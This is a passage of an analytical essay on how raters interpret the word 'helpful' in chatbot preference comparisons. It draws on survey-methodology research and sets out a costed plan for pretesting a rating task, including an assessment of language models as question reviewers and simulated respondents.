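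| Evidence about a fact | "Given what you know, do you think that this model output is true?" | Noise, because they are judging different things | Make sure everyone is judging the same fact |
| Evidence about preferences | "Do you think that most people would find this offensive?" | The finding, if both have the same people in mind | Check whose preferences raters are reporting, and leave "helpful" open |
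| Authority | "Do you think the system should not be able to produce this output?" | The finding, because each has cast a vote | Check that raters have read the answers and know what they are deciding |

Even when raters are meant to extend the designers' judgment, an error may not be the rater's fault. If the instructions don't mention distressed users, Ruth couldn't have known what the company wanted. If the designers disagree about this pair, she hasn't misread anything, because the company hasn't finished deciding what it means by "helpful".

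Raters' errors are harmless only when they cancel out as the answers are combined. Eleven raters who each judge a fact correctly 60 percent of the time will produce a correct majority about 75 percent of the time if their mistakes are independent. If they all misread the question in the same way, the majority is no more reliable than one rater.

Few companies could claim that their raters have authority, because they hire whoever a labelling company can find and keep the right to remove them. Coyne warns that a company might say it deferred to its raters while controlling the result, and so appear less responsible for any harm. An untested question carries a similar risk, because a company can describe the resulting confusion as a diversity of views.

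Raters often can't tell whether their role is to apply company policy, their own standards or the community's. Coyne quotes the InstructGPT instructions, which told raters to ensure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". A rater following them could take any of the three roles. Coyne calls the resulting mixture fragmentation and suspects that it partly explains why raters so often disagree. He adds that raters may not be able to put the dilemma into words, so asking them which role they had in mind may not work.

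Hypothetical questions might work better. The interviewer could ask Ruth whether she would change her choice if she learned that the company preferred the gentle answer, and then whether she would change it if she learned that most dog owners did. A rater standing in for the company should say yes to the first question, and a rater reporting what most people want should say yes to the second. A rater who is voting has no reason to say yes to either.

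### Prescribing or describing

Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) make a related distinction in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*. In prescriptive labelling, designers write one belief into the guidelines and raters apply it. In descriptive labelling, designers want to record what raters themselves believe, as a survey would. Prescriptive labelling corresponds closely to Coyne's extension role, and descriptive labelling to evidence about preferences. Neither fits a question of fact very well, such as whether a dose is correct, because the answer doesn't depend on the guidelines or on what raters believe.

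Under prescriptive labelling, disagreement means that raters have misapplied the guidelines or that the guidelines are inadequate, and either way something needs fixing. Under descriptive labelling, it may be the result the researchers wanted or it may be a mistake, and they can't tell which from the labels alone. A descriptive project therefore needs interviews at least as much as a prescriptive one, even though it has no official meaning for raters to follow.

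Röttger and colleagues randomly divided 60 people into three groups of 20 and had them label the same 200 tweets as hateful or not.

| What raters saw | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?", with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| The same question as the second group, with only a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

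Correcting for chance makes a large difference here. The published figures imply that people who labelled at random but used "hateful" as often as the first group would still have agreed about 67 percent of the time.

Because the groups were random, the people with detailed guidelines probably held views as varied as those in the first group. But two raters in the first group disagreed about 26 percent of tweets, while two raters with the guidelines disagreed about only 6 percent, so the guidelines removed about three-quarters of the disagreement. This would suit a platform that wants its own policy enforced, but a project that wants to learn what people find hateful would have lost most of the differences it was trying to record, even though its agreement score would have looked much better.

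The short definition had little visible effect on agreement. The people who received it disagreed about much the same tweets as those asked for their personal feelings, so Röttger and colleagues conclude that they mostly applied their own views. A company that adds one sentence about "helpful" may therefore think it has set the word's meaning when it has mostly collected opinions. Röttger and colleagues argue that such mixed data are poor for either purpose, since they neither show a clear range of beliefs nor reflect one belief consistently.

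Röttger and colleagues think descriptive data need dozens or even hundreds of raters per item to capture a representative spread of beliefs, and they mention a project that asked 641 people about only 15 examples. With two raters, the company would learn that people disagree about the reply to the dog owner, but not whether they split evenly or only one in twenty dissents.

### Repairing a question or mapping its meanings

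Cognitive interviewers have a similar disagreement about their purpose. Some think they should look for departures from the designer's meaning so that the question can be repaired. Others want to map the meanings people bring to the question, whether or not the designer intended them. *Cognitive Interviewing Methodology* (Miller, Willson and colleagues, 2014) takes the second view, which it calls interpretivist and traces to sociology. Gordon Willis, who wrote the foreword, recalls that audiences in the 1990s asked whether psychologists like him were overlooking what other disciplines knew about how people answer. He now credits the book with changing the question from what is wrong with a survey item to how the item functions and where it can usefully be asked.

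A single study can combine the two views. *How patients with insomnia interpret and respond to the consensus sleep diary* reports two analyses of the same interviews. In the "reparative" analysis, researchers sorted patients' difficulties under headings such as clarity and response categories, decided whether to change the diary's design or translation, and then held five more interviews. In the "descriptive" analysis, they studied how patients filled in the diary. *Please speak in Hindi*, a study of questions about digital access in North India, also has both aims. Its interviewers looked for interpretations that didn't match what the researchers intended and for differences in how culturally diverse people understood the same concept.

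In practice, an interviewer has to find out how raters read the question before anyone can call one reading a departure, so the views differ mainly over what to do with the readings. If Ruth and Karim are there to apply the company's judgment, the company can use the readings to write better instructions. If the company wants their own preferences, it should leave the wording alone and publish the readings with the data, so that anyone who trains a model on the choices knows that "helpful" meant "answers the question" to some raters and "eases the distress" to others.

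### Should anyone explain the question?

If raters are supposed to share the designers' meaning, someone could explain it to them. Survey researchers have long disagreed about whether interviewers should do this. Under strict standardisation, interviewers read every question word for word and answer a request for help with something like "whatever it means to you". Its defenders, such as Floyd Fowler and Thomas Mangione, argue that interviewers who improvise may mislead people. Its critics, such as Lucy Suchman and Brigitte Jordan, argue that people can understand the same words differently, so surveys should standardise the meaning instead.

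Michael Schober and Frederick Conrad published an experiment on this question in 1997, which they had described in an earlier conference paper, *How Interviewers' Conversational Flexibility Affects the Accuracy of Survey Data*. Twenty-two Census Bureau interviewers telephoned just over forty people in a laboratory and asked them 12 questions from government surveys. People answered about invented situations, shown on floor plans, receipts or short texts, so the researchers knew the correct answers. Half the situations were straightforward and half were awkward. For example, a person asked how many half bathrooms a house had might see a floor plan with a small room containing only one fixture. The official definition requires two fixtures, so that room doesn't count.

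All the interviewers had learned the definitions, but only half could explain them.

| | Strict standardisation | Interviewers free to explain |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, straightforward situations | 97% | 98% |
| Correct answers, awkward situations | 28% | 87% |
| Median length of interview | 3.4 minutes | 11.5 minutes |

Explanations tripled accuracy in the awkward situations but also more than tripled the time. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how common such situations are. If they made up one in ten, overall accuracy would rise from about 90 to 97 percent. The interviewers who could explain gave wrong information in about 7 percent of the cases in which they gave any, though people often answered correctly anyway.

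*Clarifying Question Meaning in a Household Telephone Survey* (Conrad and Schober, 2000) then tested the method on people answering about their own lives. Interviewers called 227 people twice, about a week apart. The first interview was always standardised, and in the second about half the people had an interviewer who could explain the questions. One person first reported that five people lived in the home, including a sister at college, but changed the answer to four when the second interviewer explained that the survey leaves out anyone away at school. People changed 22 percent of their answers when the second interviewer could explain and 11 percent when they could not. Of the purchases people reported, 95 percent fitted the official definitions with explanations and 57 percent without.

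The agencies that ran these surveys had already pretested the questions. Conrad and Schober conclude that pretesting and rewording alone can't easily remove such misunderstandings, because people may know the words but not how they apply to an unusual situation. Raters have a similar problem when the instructions don't cover a pair. There is little support for the main objection, that interviewers who improvise would each get different answers. *Can Conversational Interviewing Improve Survey Response Quality without Increasing Interviewer Effects?* (West, Conrad and colleagues, 2018) reports a national face-to-face experiment in which explanations improved the answers without substantially increasing differences between interviewers.

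In all these studies, an agency had the right to decide what counted as a half bathroom or as living at home, but opinion questions have no official answer to check against. In *The Benefits of Conversational Interviewing Are Independent of Who Asks the Questions*, Hubbard, Conrad and Antoun (2020) asked 490 people five opinion questions and five factual ones twice in the same telephone call. On the opinion questions, people changed 27.8 percent of their answers when the interviewer could explain the questions the second time and 19.7 percent when the interviewer could not. The effect was largest when interviewers defined the labels on a scale (40 against 23 percent).

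Hubbard and colleagues infer that people understood the questions better, since earlier studies had linked such changes to better understanding. That inference is weaker for opinions. One definition said that "extremely risky" drowsy driving causes an accident every time, so people who had used the label in its ordinary sense had to choose another answer. The overall pattern held without that question, but it still shows only that definitions change opinions. A definition of "helpful" would probably change raters' choices too, and whether that is an improvement depends on whose meaning the company wanted.

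Some developers already explain things to raters as they work. OpenAI's researchers answered InstructGPT raters' questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room, which suits raters who are extending the researchers' judgment. Anthropic used a Slack channel for hard cases in its 2022 project, which Coyne sees as a minor inconsistency because the company otherwise wanted raters' own understanding of "helpful". But a chat room helps only raters who realise they need help. In the sample of telephone interviews that Conrad and Schober transcribed, people asked for clarification on 6 of 165 questions, while interviewers volunteered it on 137. Ruth and Karim had no doubts, so neither would have posted a question.

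### One question or several

Coyne recommends collecting a separate judgment of each quality, from raters suited to judging it. He points out that "helpful" isn't a single quality and cites research that divides it into correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. None of the four covers what Karim cared about, so a company that adopted this list still wouldn't measure it.

In the dog owner's case, the company could ask a vet whether early treatment usually works and ask bereaved owners which reply would have left them better off. Their answers would not settle whether to choose honesty or comfort when a reply offers only one of them. Coyne thinks that companies' interest in how their chatbots speak is a fairly strong reason to let designers decide style and helpfulness. This seems right for tone, but it does not make the company a good judge of whether the man was helped.

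Separate questions would reduce the disagreement but not end it. Karim already accepts that the blunt answer is true, and Ruth might well accept that the gentle one is kinder. They differ over whether truth or kindness matters more, and the company will have to settle that when it combines the scores to train a model. Coyne acknowledges that his proposal leaves this problem open, and suggests asking again whether designers, evidence or a representative group should decide.

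The interviewer could also ask both raters what a better reply would say. Both might describe one that tells the man that earlier treatment would probably have saved the dog and that most owners would have waited until morning too. Their choices could not have shown this agreement, because the screen offered only two other replies.

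## How would one pretest a preference task, and can a language model do part of it?

The following plan is a proposal for an invented task. It combines methods that survey researchers have mostly tried on questionnaires, one or two at a time. A company could reasonably set different thresholds.

A company wants to buy 100,000 comparisons from a labelling firm. Raters will see an everyday request and two chatbot answers, and the draft question is "Which response is more helpful?" The designers want everyone to choose the answer that does more for the person who wrote the request. If they wanted to measure raters' own tastes, they would need a different plan, with no correct choices fixed in advance.

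The costs below assume that raters earn $28 an hour, the lowest rate paid for the Community Alignment dataset, and take three minutes per comparison. The raters in the mouse-tracking study read a word in about a third of a second, so they would need just over two minutes to read two 200-word answers, plus time to read the request and choose. At three minutes, a comparison costs $1.40 and the whole collection costs $140,000. The staff hours and the $100 an hour for designers, interviewers and analysts are also assumptions. The table leaves out the fees that labelling companies and platforms charge.

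| Stage | Output | Go on when | Staff hours | Rater hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write down the meaning | One page, and 20 hard pairs with a winner for each | All three designers accept every winner | 24 | 0 | $2,400 |
| Expert review | A list of suspected faults | The team has fixed the obvious faults and turned the rest into probes | 12 | 0 | $1,200 |
| 15 interviews | Each rater's reading of the question | No two raters share a misreading | 70 | 15 | $7,420 |
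| 10 interviews on the new wording | The same | The same | 48 | 10 | $5,080 |
| Written probes to 100 raters | The rough share of raters with each reading | At most one usable answer in ten shows a misreading | 20 | 67 | $3,876 |
| Old against new wording, 454 raters | Choices on hard and ordinary pairs | The new wording produces clearly more of the designers' winners | 20 | 227 | $8,356 |
| **Total before collection** | | | 194 | 319 | $28,332 |
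| 5,000 repeated pairs during collection | How often raters reverse a choice | Raters repeat at least 80% of choices for every kind of request | 16 | 250 | $8,600 |

### How the stages work

A hard pair is one where different readings of "helpful" lead to different choices. To find such pairs, three designers independently pick a winner in each of about thirty candidate pairs, then compare their choices.

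| Request | One answer | The other answer | Designers' decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| What to pack for a weekend hike with a toddler | A list of twelve things | "What time of year are you going?" | The list, because the user can start packing and correct it later |
| Translate a note to a landlord into Spanish | Fluent, but with one wrong date | Stiff, but accurate | The accurate one, because a wrong date could cost the user money |
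| "Is my poem any good?" | Warm praise without details | Two specific faults, politely put | No agreement, so the pair leaves the set |

If the designers can't agree about honest criticism of the poem, raters won't either, and the company should either settle the question or tell raters that both choices are acceptable. The designers may also all be wrong about what helps, so where the company can reach the people who wrote the requests, it should ask them which answer they would have preferred.

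Two survey methodologists then review the question separately, on the screen that raters will use. Expert reviewers often disagree, so the interviewers ask about any fault that only one reviewer reports.

The first 15 interviews follow the protocol from the deposit example, in which the rater makes every choice before the interviewer asks any questions. Lenzner and colleagues advise choosing participants who resemble the main sample in age, sex and education, so the company needs to recruit from the pool of raters who will do the work. If a third of raters share a misreading and half the interviews with them reveal it, the interviewer has a 94 percent chance of hearing it at least once in 15 interviews, but only a 74 percent chance of hearing it at least twice. Rewording the question after every report would mean acting on false alarms, so the company adds any misreading that comes up only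 once to the written probes to check whether other raters share it.

The designers need new raters for the next ten interviews, because the first fifteen have already discussed the word. If two of the ten share a misreading, the designers revise the question again and hold another round. After a third failure, they should stop rewording, because the evidence on repairs is discouraging. They should instead split the question in two or teach raters the intended meaning with worked examples.

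The 100 raters who receive written probes use the real software, so this stage also serves as a rehearsal. Lenzner and colleagues recommend a rehearsal with 10 to 200 people, who usually aren't told that it is a test. The probes come after the last comparison. If 14 percent of the answers are unusable, as in the German study of web probing, 86 remain. Nine misreadings among those would mean that between about 6 and 19 percent of all raters misread the question. The limit of one in ten comes from the earlier example, where two readings conflicted on 40 percent of pairs, so that one misreading rater in ten would spoil 4 percent of judgments. A company that can't accept that would need to set a lower limit and probe more people.

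In the randomised comparison, each rater judges five hard pairs and five ordinary ones. With 227 raters per version, the company can detect a difference of six or seven percentage points on either kind. If the new wording works, the difference on the hard pairs should be much larger. If it brings one rater in five to the intended reading, the share choosing the designers' winners should rise by about 20 points. The ordinary pairs show how much the wording matters for the data the company will collect. If results on them hardly change, the misreading does little harm there, and the company can use the shorter question.

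During collection, each rater sees about one pair in twenty a second time. A rater who slips on one choice in ten will make the same choice both times on about 82 percent of these pairs, so a rate below 80 percent on medical requests, for example, suggests that slips are not the only cause. The company would then interview three raters about medical requests before dismissing anyone.

### What the plan costs by comparison

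Testing before collection costs about a fifth as much as the comparisons, which cost $140,000. The proportion falls as rater pay or the size of the project rises. At $90 an hour, the highest rate for Community Alignment, the comparisons would cost $450,000 and the testing about $48,000. For a dataset of Community Alignment's size, paid at $28 an hour, the testing would cost about 9 percent as much as the comparisons.

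The plan makes no sense for a project of 10,000 comparisons, because the testing would cost twice as much as the data. A small team could instead write down its intended meaning and hold only two rounds of six interviews, which would take about 72 hours of the team's time and $336 in rater pay. If a third of raters share a misreading, and half the interviews with those raters reveal it, each round would have about a two in three chance of exposing it.

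The full plan would take perhaps six weeks. The company could save a week by putting the written probes at the end of the randomised comparison, but it might then discover a misreading only after paying 454 people.

### Objections from people who run rating projects

Guidelines often change every week, but most changes probably add a rule for some awkward case and leave the main question alone, so testing that question is still useful. If the main question changes every week, the designers probably haven't decided what they want. For each new rule, the company could hold three half-hour interviews at a cost of roughly $640. Three interviews will miss most problems, but fifteen over five weeks are enough to catch a common misreading that survives the changes. The company should also record which version of the instructions applied to each judgment.

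Labelling companies may object to clients talking to their raters. The client can ask for 25 one-hour interviews in the contract, along with a weekly tally of the questions raters ask their managers. Managers shouldn't sit in on the interviews, because a rater who fears losing work has good reason to hide confusion. If the labelling company refuses, the client can recruit people with similar backgrounds elsewhere, but these recruits won't have had the same training and may read the question differently.

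Expert raters and crowdworkers can choose different answers even when they read the question the same way. A pharmacist may reject an answer because it recommends a dangerous dose, while a crowdworker who doesn't know the dose is dangerous prefers it, though both may have read "helpful" as the designers intended. Interviewers therefore have to ask raters how they understood the question as well as which answer they chose. If both kinds of rater will work on the project, the 15 interviews have to be split between two groups. Suppose a third of one group shares a misreading, and an interview with someone who has it reveals it half the time. Seven interviews with that group would have only a 72 percent chance of exposing it. Interviewing ten people from each group would cost about $2,100 more.

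Interviews can also prime the people who take part. The company can easily keep the 25 interviewees out of the main collection. Within the interview, probes can affect later choices, so raters make their choices before the first probe. Thinking aloud may still make them more careful than usual. The company can check this roughly by comparing their choices with those of the 100 raters who judged the same pairs in silence, although with so few interviews only a large difference would show.

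### Language models as reviewers of the wording

Gligorić, in *Valid Survey Response Simulations*, puts the cost of a four-week survey at $20,000 and proposes using language models to try out questions first. *LLMs for survey pretesting* (2026) tested review by language models on 20 survey questions written with deliberate faults, with seven established questions as controls. The best method, a guided simulation of a cognitive interview, found 75 percent of the faults with few false alarms. Reviewing 20 questions took less than an hour and cost a few dollars.

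That was the best of several methods, however. Structured prompts that worked well on open-weight models did poorly on the one proprietary model in the study, and the open-weight models were much worse at telling flawed questions from sound ones. A company would not know how well its chosen model and prompt work without testing them on faults it had planted itself. Researchers can also plant only the kinds of fault they already know about, and it may be harder to detect when people misread an ordinary word without saying so.

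In late 2023, Metheney and Yehle took 262 real questions from three established surveys and asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to list up to five features of each question that could lead people to interpret it differently (*Generative AI as a Safety Net for Survey Question Refinement*, 2025). Some prompts told the model it was a survey expert or a linguist. People then sorted the output into 11 kinds of fault, and one of the researchers reviewed the same questions herself.

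The models' verdicts matched hers about 80 percent of the time. This figure overstates how well the models find faults, because most questions don't have most faults, and many of the matches are cases where neither reported one. In about 15 percent of cases only the model reported a fault, and in about 5 percent only the researcher did. By a rough calculation from the published averages, the models found about two-thirds of the faults on her list, and about three in five of the faults they reported were not on it. Some of those extra faults may be real, since one expert can miss some.

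The models flagged a vague term in 98 percent of their reviews, which makes that warning useless. They also flagged a question for presuming that the respondent had no passport, because they weren't given the earlier question that filtered out people with passports. Giving the models the role of survey expert produced more comments about answer options and double-barreled questions, which is what a user would want. But GPT-4 also reported more "problems" that the researcher didn't recognise than GPT-3.5 did. Metheney and Yehle had expected the often-revised World Values Survey to draw fewer comments than a newer survey about local government, but it drew slightly more.

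Some of the output explained why people might *answer* a question differently, for example because they work in technology, instead of why they might *understand* it differently. This mistake matters especially for rating tasks, because it treats real differences in preference as a fault in the wording. These comments tended to come late in the list of five, which suggests that the models added them to reach the required number. A prompt should therefore allow the model to report no problems.

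In a smaller test, described in *ChatGPTest* (Olivos and Liu, 2024), GPT-4 found real faults in a survey question but also reported false ones. The question, written by a student, asked how often people visit parks and gardens off campus, with the options "never", "1–2 days a week" and "3–4 days a week". GPT-4 correctly identified that the options left out people who go less than once a week or more than four days. With a slightly different prompt, it also wrongly reported that someone who goes two days a week could choose either of the last two options. It suggested adding examples of natural environments, although the question already gave some.

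They also tested GPT-4 on seven questions that a survey researcher had improved in earlier work. GPT-4 replaced the rare word "somatic" and produced one version that they thought better than the expert's. But it also changed "4 weeks" to "past month", which is less precise, and missed the difficulty in a statement built around the noun "security". Olivos and Liu judged the rewordings themselves, without asking respondents, so the test doesn't show whether the changes help people answer.

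### Simulated respondents

Hazra, Clark and colleagues (2026), in *UNEXPECTEDPARROTS*, had a language model play 50 different people answering a draft questionnaire, and kept the reasoning it produced before each answer. A second model read this reasoning and listed possible faults. The researchers wanted to find questions that different people could interpret differently, not to predict what people would answer.

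One draft question asked how often people had come across AI-generated content in the past month. One simulated person, unfamiliar with the technology, couldn't judge and chose "not sure", while another, very familiar with it, chose "often" because he would be good at spotting it. The question mixed how much AI content people had seen with how much they could recognise. A cognitive interviewer would want to find this kind of fault, because real respondents could give either answer without hesitating.

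The researchers compared three sources of criticism for one 112-question survey experiment about AI-generated misinformation. Four of them agreed on a scale from 0 (wrong or irrelevant) to 3 (ignoring it could seriously compromise the results), then divided most of the criticisms among themselves, with one person scoring each.

| Source | Criticisms of questions | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| 50 simulated people and a model that read their reasoning | 82 | 2.44 |
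| A chatbot that reviewed the questionnaire directly | 34 | 2.31 |
| Six people recruited online, at $25 each | 103 | 1.53 |

The simulation made 49 good criticisms that the chatbot missed, and the chatbot made 11 that the simulation missed. On the 14 questions that all three sources criticised, the simulation's comments scored highest.

The simulation outperformed the chatbot mostly by producing more criticisms, since the average scores of the two sets didn't differ significantly. Hazra and colleagues attribute the advantage to the simulated reasoning, but the simulation's critic also used a newer model (Claude Opus 4.8 against 4.6) and had a list of known design faults. A fairer test would have given the chatbot the same model and list, so that only the simulated people differed. The four scorers had also helped create the system, and the published method doesn't mention hiding the source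 of each criticism from them.

The comparison with people is an even weaker test of pretesting. The researchers asked all six participants to fill in the survey and criticise each question, but only some wrote any criticisms, and nobody interviewed any of the six. The pilot shows that a handful of online workers write poor reviews, but a cognitive interviewer wouldn't ask them for a review. The pilot cost $200, about as much as several runs of the simulation.

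Twelve researchers then tried the system on their own studies. They lowered its estimate of how serious a fault was 199 times, raised it 51 times, and used 58 percent of the criticisms they had reviewed in a revision. A researcher who studies women's access to digital finance in Ethiopia found a fault on the list that her team had already corrected during fieldwork. The survey had asked women without a phone whether "that phone" had an active SIM card. Other participants doubted the simulated people, and one called the Indian ones "a very 1980s archetype", though he still thought the criticisms were sound.

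Simulated people also tend to agree with each other too much. Bafna, MacComas and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?*, simulated each of 1,271 people in a Baltimore survey from that person's earlier answers. Before the next survey began, they registered predictions for 22 new questions. The simulation ranked the questions well by average answer (a correlation of 0.71), so a designer could use it to spot questions where nearly everyone would choose the top of the scale. It ranked them less well by how much people's answers varied (0.31). For example, 85 percent of simulated respondents said they walked "a few times a week", against 16 percent of real ones. The simulation also predicted that 4 percent of residents would know nothing about a neighbourhood called Homeland, but the real figure was 56 percent.

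Bafna and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether the simulation could find comprehension problems, but both results are discouraging for that use. A misreading held by a third of raters might not appear among 50 simulated raters who mostly answer alike. A model that overestimates what people know is also likely to miss people who don't know a word, like the interview participants who were unfamiliar with "civil disobedience".

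### Finding the hard pairs

Language models may be more useful at the start of the plan, when designers need hard pairs. *Co-DETECT* (2025) is a tool for researchers still writing their labelling guidelines. The researcher supplies a draft and 500 to 1,000 texts. GPT-4.1 labels each text, reports its confidence and, when confidence is low, proposes a rule for such cases. A second model groups similar cases and writes a general rule for each group. The researcher accepts, edits or rejects the rules and runs the process again.

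Ten people tried the tool on their own material, including five co-authors who had not worked with it before. Six of the ten thought it identified relevant edge cases clearly, and nine thought it might reveal some they didn't know about. Three participants also checked 41 sampled texts and judged that the rules described 33 of them well. Four of the ten worried that the tool had overlooked edge cases, and the study can't show whether they were right because nobody independently searched the texts for missed cases.

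The method looks for texts on which the model is unsure, so it misses cases where the model confidently applies the wrong meaning. GPT-4.1 also labelled three datasets more accurately with the extended guidelines. The gain was biggest on positive emotions, nearly all of which it had missed with the first draft. This shows that the rules help a model, but people might find a long list of rules harder to follow.

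The company in the plan could run 1,000 pairs through such a process with its one-page definition and have the designers judge the cases that come up. The designers should make their own choices before considering the proposed rules. If a model proposes a rule that a clarifying question is less helpful than a guess, and the designers accept it, the instructions will contain the model's standard of helpfulness.

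### Why a chatbot is a doubtful witness

Developers train chatbots on preference data, so what a chatbot treats as helpful depends partly on what earlier raters took the word to mean. Suppose many of those raters were like Marta, the invented rater who preferred the long answer about the deposit because it taught her more. A chatbot trained on their choices will probably favour long answers too. If the company asked it to play fifty raters, it might choose the long answer all fifty times and give sensible reasons. The company would then take this agreement as evidence that its question was clear, although the agreement came from the earlier raters' misreading.

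Apart from this circularity, a chatbot's default views are narrower than people's. The values in the English answers of the 21 models that Zhang and colleagues tested matched only 41 percent of the human preferences, though the range widened when the researchers asked for four different answers at once. The same probably applies to readings of a question. A company should ask the model for ten different things that "helpful" could mean to a rater, because asking ten times what it means may produce the same reading each time.

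Hazra and colleagues argue that the simulated people don't need to be accurate, because a question that allows four incompatible readings is defective no matter who came up with them. This is the best argument for using a chatbot despite its training. Its weakness is that nearly every question allows several readings if somebody looks hard enough, as the 98 percent rate of vague-term warnings suggests. A chatbot can suggest readings, but designers need real raters to show which readings people hold, and how commonly, before they can decide what to fix.

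The company could measure how well its chatbot predicts raters' readings at almost no cost. Before the first interview, someone asks the model for its list of readings, much as Bafna and colleagues registered their predictions before the survey. The interviewers don't see the list, so they can't go looking for what it contains. After the fifteenth interview, the team compares the list with what raters said. The team adds any listed reading that no rater mentioned to the written probes, to find out whether it is rare or one that no rater has. If raters had a reading that the list lacks, the company would have missed it by skipping the interviews, which cost $12,500 for both rounds, or about 9 percent of the price of the comparisons.
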